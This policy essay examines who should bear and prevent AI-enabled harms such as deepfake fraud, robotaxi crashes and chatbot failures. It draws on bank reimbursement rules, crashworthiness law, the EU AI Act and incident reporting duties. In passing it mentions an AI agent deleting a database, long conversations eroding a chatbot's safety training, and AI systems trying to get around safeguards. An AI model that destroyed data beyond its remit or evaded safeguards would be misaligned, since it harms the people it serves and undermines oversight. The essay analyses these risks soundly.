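| **Cost** | 3: one short recording | 2: late payments, staff time | 1: banks pay, and may pass it on |
| **Freedom** | 2: a small burden on honest users | 1: customers wait for their own money to move | 3: restricts almost nobody |
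| **Equity** | 1: shuts out people who have lost their voice | 3: the same for everyone | 2: leaves out larger companies |
| **Stigma** | 3: none | 3: none, if every customer faces it | 2: claimants may have to defend their judgement |
| **Preferences** | 2: few people would object | 1: many would find it annoying | 3: popular with customers |
| **Feasibility** | 2: hard to enforce on free software | 3: banks already hold some payments | 3: already running in Britain |
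| **Total, equal weights** | 14 | 15 | 15 |

With equal weights, the options have similar scores. If effectiveness counts four times as much as the other criteria, the hold scores highest with 21 points, against 18 for reimbursement and 17 for the consent check. If freedom and preferences each count double instead, reimbursement scores highest with 21 and the hold comes last with 17. A company treasurer who has read about Arup might well choose the first set of weights, while a customer trying to pay a builder on a Friday afternoon might well choose the second. The scores can't settle that disagreement, but both people can see from them that they disagree about how much each criterion should count.

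The effectiveness ratings cover only fraud. Of the three measures, only the hold could also stop an honest mistake, so a planner who counted mistakes too would rate it even further ahead of the other two.

Scoring also treats the measures as alternatives, when one may lead to another. A bank that has to refund its customers gains a reason to hold suspicious payments. The column for reimbursement omits that benefit, which may be the best argument for the scheme.

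### What each party controls and stands to lose

**Developers** control most of the vehicle column. They choose what a model learns, what it refuses and how it responds when a conversation becomes dangerous. They know more than anyone about how their systems work, but they may know little about what happens afterwards. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that companies further down the supply chain can adapt a model in ways that weaken its safety features. These companies are hard to regulate because there are so many of them, which is one reason some people want to place duties on the original developer.

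Developers gain much more from preventing harms that would lose them customers or get them sued than from preventing harm to strangers. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of "social system harms", such as damage to the news media or to elections. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, and its parent company, Alphabet, named no such risk in its filings before or after. A company could work to prevent a harm without disclosing it, but a safety team would probably struggle to get money for harms that don't affect the company's finances.

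**Platforms** control the channel between the AI system and the host, including adverts, accounts and the removal of posts. They can see one scam reach thousands of people, while each victim's bank sees a single payment. They have little incentive to stop scams, because a fraudulent advert brings in revenue until someone removes it, and checking advertisers costs money. In Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026), UK Finance, the banks' trade body, accuses technology companies of profiting from fraud and points out that two thirds of authorised payment scams begin on their platforms. UK Finance has an interest in sharing the bill, and by its own figures, the scams that begin on platforms account for only about a third of the losses. Still, its complaint seems fair, because the platform earns money from the advert and the bank pays the refund.

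**Banks** control many of the entries under the technical environment, during and after the event. They know the history of both accounts, but they can't hear what a caller is telling the customer. If a bank owes nothing when a customer authorises a payment, it mainly loses money and goodwill by holding that payment. Not every regulator thinks banks are doing enough. *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that more than 10 percent of people in Ireland reported being a victim of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9 percent in 2019. Those figures cover fraud of every kind, so they don't show how much of it involves AI.

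**Other deployers** include robotaxi operators, hospitals and companies that use AI agents. They decide what the system can access, so they are the natural ones to withhold a database password or require a second approval. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University recommends that deployers assess their particular use instead of every risk the model might pose, working backwards from the harms that use could cause. Deployers have good reason to do this when they are also the host, as with a deleted database. They have less reason when someone else is harmed, as in Arkansas, where people with disabilities lost hours of home care.

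**Regulators** control much of the social-environment column, and by binding every company at once they can change what everyone else gains or loses. But they usually know the least. Gailmard and colleagues point out that American agencies already have powers over unsafe or deceptive products, including recalls, but lack information about where AI causes harm. They also lack money. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, 400 times as much. (One figure is an annual budget and the other an investment, so the ratio gives only a sense of scale.)

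One party is rarely best at everything a measure requires. The Knight Institute essay borrows four tests from the regulatory scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. It applies them to intimate images that end up in training data without consent. A model developer can require its data suppliers by contract to remove such images. The supplier is better placed to remove them, because one clean-up serves every model trained on the data. A victims' service such as StopNCII, which keeps digital fingerprints of reported images but not the images themselves, is independent and has the trust of the people shown. A sensible arrangement would use all three, with the developer paying much of the cost.

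### Who pays for a fraudulent payment

Several governments have tried to change these incentives by deciding in advance who bears the loss from a scam.

| | Who pays or has to act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **UK** | The sending and receiving banks split the refund equally | In force since October 2024 |
| **EU** | Banks refund customers tricked by someone posing as the bank; a platform that ignored a report of the scam repays the bank | Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 |
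| **Singapore** | The bank pays for a phishing loss if it neglected its duties, the telecoms company if only it did, and otherwise the customer | In force since December 2024 |
| **Australia** | Banks, telecoms companies and platforms have to take reasonable steps against scams or face large fines | Parliament passed the law in February 2025; ministers apply it industry by industry |

The British split gives the receiving bank a reason to check who opens its accounts, which the victim's own bank can't do. The EU's rule for platforms is narrower because it rewards them for reacting to reports of scams but not for looking for scams themselves. Singapore's scheme covers people whose details criminals stole through a fake website, but not a finance director who is deceived into approving a transfer to someone posing as an executive. Australia relies on duties and penalties, and victims generally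 have to show that a company failed in its duties to get compensation.

Britain has published the most useful results. Banks there have returned most of the covered losses, but authorised fraud still cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22 percent more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorised fraud, in which criminals pay themselves without the customer's approval, fell by 2 percent. Reimbursement was compulsory in both periods, so the comparison can't show whether losses would have been higher without it. It does suggest that making banks pay has not been enough. UK Finance has responded by asking for stronger obligations on technology and telecoms companies.

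All four schemes apply only when someone has been deceived, so they don't cover the same payment made by honest mistake. British law lets a bank hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours, but only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty. A bank that suspected an AI agent had misread an invoice couldn't use that power.

Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to check the payee's name before a transfer. If a bank skips the check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it has to refund the payer, whether the wrong number came from a criminal or a typing error. This is probably the clearest existing example of a rule that assigns a measure against both misuse and accident to the party best able to carry it out.

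### Liability for making a crash worse

In the 1960s, American courts had to decide whether a manufacturer is responsible for injuries in a crash the manufacturer didn't cause. In February 1964, Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when it collided head-on with another vehicle. The car's solid steering shaft, which began slightly ahead of the front tyres, shot backwards into his head. Larsen claimed that a better design would have made his injuries less severe, not that the shaft had caused the collision. General Motors replied that it had no duty to make cars safe to crash in, because crashing was not their intended purpose.

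Another federal appeals court had accepted this argument in 1966, but the Eighth Circuit rejected it in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). The judges reasoned that a carmaker knows many of its cars will crash, "with or without fault of the user", so it must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. They cited Haddon in a footnote for the share of vehicles that would at some time injure or kill someone. They allowed Larsen to take his claim to trial without deciding whether the Corvair was badly designed.

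The judges also limited what a carmaker could owe. Manufacturers are "not insurers", and a defect that didn't cause the crash makes them liable only for the added harm:

liability = actual injury − injury the crash would probably have caused without the defect

General Motors objected that nobody could separate the two. The judges answered that courts already divide damages in other kinds of cases, and that the difficulty of doing so was no reason to leave the injured person with nothing. This principle became known as *crashworthiness*.

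The reasoning in *Larsen* fits the San Francisco robotaxi crash well. Under it, Cruise could owe damages for dragging the pedestrian even if the Nissan's driver was entirely to blame for the first collision, whether he hit her carelessly or on purpose.

But she was a pedestrian, whereas Larsen was in the car. Streetsblog's *Bringing auto safety standards into the 21st century* (2013) quotes a later Eighth Circuit ruling, *Passwaters v. General Motors Corporation*. The judges noted how often pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists use the roads, and extended the duty to them. A similar extension would matter for AI because many of the people it harms never used it.

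*Crashworthy Code* (Choi, 2019) proposes applying crashworthiness to software that can cause physical injury. According to Margot Kaminski's review in Jotwell, the paper argues that software is so complex that no amount of testing can guarantee it won't fail. A company could spend heavily on quality and still release an error that would appal a jury, so a court has no good way to judge whether the company did enough to prevent failures. But the court can examine whether the company used known methods of *fault tolerance*, which limit the damage between the start of a failure and its end.

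Choi's proposal would move much of the legal argument from the pre-event row of Haddon's matrix to the event row. A court in the Tempe case could ask why Uber's car had no working backup when its main software failed, without deciding how good that software should have been. If an AI agent wiped a database, its owner might similarly ask why one command could delete everything, although Choi's proposal doesn't cover that loss because it isn't a physical injury.

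Some scholars think this asks too little of manufacturers. Rustad proposes *strict liability* for the makers of defective software in driverless vehicles, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Under Choi's approach, a company with good fault tolerance might owe nothing to someone its software injured. Choi doubts that strict liability is workable, and others fear that heavy damages would keep useful products off the market. Brookings' *Products liability and driverless cars* argues that existing law already gives manufacturers very strong incentives and that they don't need special protection. But existing law doesn't set out how a jury should assess millions of lines of code, though it may well suffice for a car with faulty brakes.

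Proof is the most serious practical problem. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2006), plaintiffs in many American jurisdictions face a "dramatically higher" burden in crashworthiness cases than in ordinary product cases. They have to show what made their injuries worse, and sometimes how badly they would have been hurt with a safer design. A family suing over a chatbot would need to show how a conversation would have gone with better safeguards, using logs and models that the company controls. Courts could ease this burden by making companies preserve and share the records, or by making them prove which part of the harm they didn't cause.

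American courts are also often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs someone only money, which would exclude most deepfake fraud. A fraudster's decision to commit a crime may break the legal link between the product and the harm. The judges in *Passwaters* noted that Iowa law generally leaves this kind of question to a jury, but that case was about a collision, and a jury might see a deliberate crime differently.

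Burke Robertson (2024) recommends that courts treat a human driver and the car's automation as one system when dividing liability. That would have suited the Uber crash, where the operator was watching a television show and the company had given her a job that makes inattention likely. Burke Robertson also wants customers to bring fraud and warranty claims when manufacturers exaggerate what their cars can do, so that companies pay for a defect before it hurts anyone.

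Choi has since argued for a broader kind of negligence liability. In an article quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*, he says that debates about AI safety focus on the technology and overlook the people who design, test and maintain it. Judging whether those people worked carefully means considering the pre-event row again. The two proposals are compatible, since a court could ask whether engineers took reasonable care both to prevent failures and to contain them.

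### Misuse that a developer should expect

The EU's AI Act reaches a similar result by requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider the risks of both the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This is use outside the intended purpose that the provider could expect, given how people behave and how systems interact. The definition doesn't depend on bad intent, so it covers both a nurse who relies on a diagnostic tool for a condition it wasn't built for and a patient who lies to the tool to get a prescription.

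Under both the Act and *Larsen*, a company can't defend itself just by saying that it never intended the product for that use. The Knight Institute essay makes the same comparison with cars, whose makers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" even when a contract or the law forbids it. This is directly relevant to OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, which relied partly on its terms of use. A company that can predict that some users will break a rule needs other safeguards as well.

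The AI Act requires precautions before anyone is hurt, and regulators enforce it, while the crashworthiness doctrine gives an injured person a claim afterwards. The Act's duty covers only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. Many voice-cloning tools and general chatbots fall outside that class, although the Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

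### Reports that leave out most of the chain

Choosing who should act requires knowing what went wrong at each point, but public records rarely contain that information. AI companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

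| Rule | Deadline | What the report has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same |
| **EU AI Act**, high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, less for deaths | A report, followed by an investigation, a risk assessment and corrective action |
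| **EU code of practice**, most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The chain of events, the root cause, failed safeguards, the response, and any pattern of near misses |

Neither state law requires a developer to separate what happened before, during and after the event. A "short description" could include a missing safeguard or a slow response, or leave out both. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to covering all three phases. But developers write the reports, and although they can explain why a safeguard failed, they may not know that a bank missed a chance to freeze an account.

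The thresholds also exclude most of the incidents discussed so far. California's law covers catastrophic risks, stolen model weights and loss of control, so the fraud on Arup would not qualify. Under the AI Act, reports on high-risk systems go to the authorities, not the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, so a bank or a hospital can't easily learn from someone else's incident.

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and recommended collecting reports from several parties when each knows something different. The Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. One study estimated that the agency's records include 91 percent of aircraft collisions with wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added detail to another 7 percent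 that others had already filed. For a deepfake fraud, the equivalent would be to collect reports from the bank, the platform and the victim, as well as from the maker of the deepfake tool if it can be identified.

Reporting systems can aim to help people learn or to hold someone responsible, and Wei and Heim found that few do both. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems if a government wants both. Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring reports only for a narrow set of grave events and keeping the rest voluntary. They warn that broad or vague requirements could overwhelm an agency with poor reports.

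A voluntary system for learning from incidents has little reason to screen reports by intent, though prosecutors would still need a separate form that covers it. People could use the system to report both an employee who almost paid a scammer posing as an executive and an AI agent that almost paid the wrong supplier, and in each case record what stopped the payment.

### Acting at the model or across the system

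Most AI safety rules concentrate on the developer and the model, for good reasons. One change to a model reaches everyone who uses it, including people who know nothing about AI safety, and developers have the money and engineers to make such changes. For some harms, such as a sexualised image of a real person, most of the damage is done once the model produces the output. The Knight Institute essay agrees that stress-testing by developers suits this case.

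The essay mainly argues that a safer model doesn't necessarily mean less harm. It compares AI policy with the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The US built a $14.5 billion flood-control system because the levees had failed, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay recommends that policymakers start with a harm and map the people and systems that produce it before choosing where to act. Work that starts from a model's capabilities tends to lead to measures applied to the model. Long conversations, for example, can weaken a chatbot's safety training in ways that a test of single replies would miss.

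In its summary of Hoffmann's findings, CSET also warns against relying on changes to models alone, and adds that harm had so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. That was a fair reading of incidents up to 2025, many of which involved simple, single-purpose systems. It is less convincing after the Hugging Face breach, which a weaker model could hardly have carried out.

The case for acting across the whole system therefore seems strongest for harms that pass through a step attackers can't easily avoid, such as a bank payment. The case for acting at the model is strongest when nobody else sees the output before it does damage, or when the AI system is trying to get around the other safeguards. The Knight Institute essay accepts that testing models is necessary and doesn't claim to settle the dispute. It argues from examples and doesn't estimate how much harm its approach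 would prevent.

Critics might worry that if banks, platforms, schools and parents all share responsibility, a developer can always blame another party that failed. British banks and technology companies already blame each other in this way. The essay regards decisions that developers now make alone as self-regulation, and its answer is that outside experts should take part in them. That would limit a developer's discretion, but it doesn't establish who pays when several parties fail together.

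*Larsen* is part of the answer, since a company can owe damages for the harm it added even when someone else started the chain of events. But subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway doesn't work when any one of several safeguards would have prevented the whole loss. Suppose either a call-back by the company or a hold by the bank would have saved all of Arup's HK$200 million. Each then appears responsible for the full amount, because there would have been no loss without its failure, and the shares add up to twice the damage.

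Someone has to choose a rule for dividing the loss. Britain's equal split between the sending and receiving banks is crude, because one may have been much more careless than the other. But the victim doesn't have to wait while the banks argue over who was more at fault, and each bank loses money whenever it lets a fraudulent payment through.
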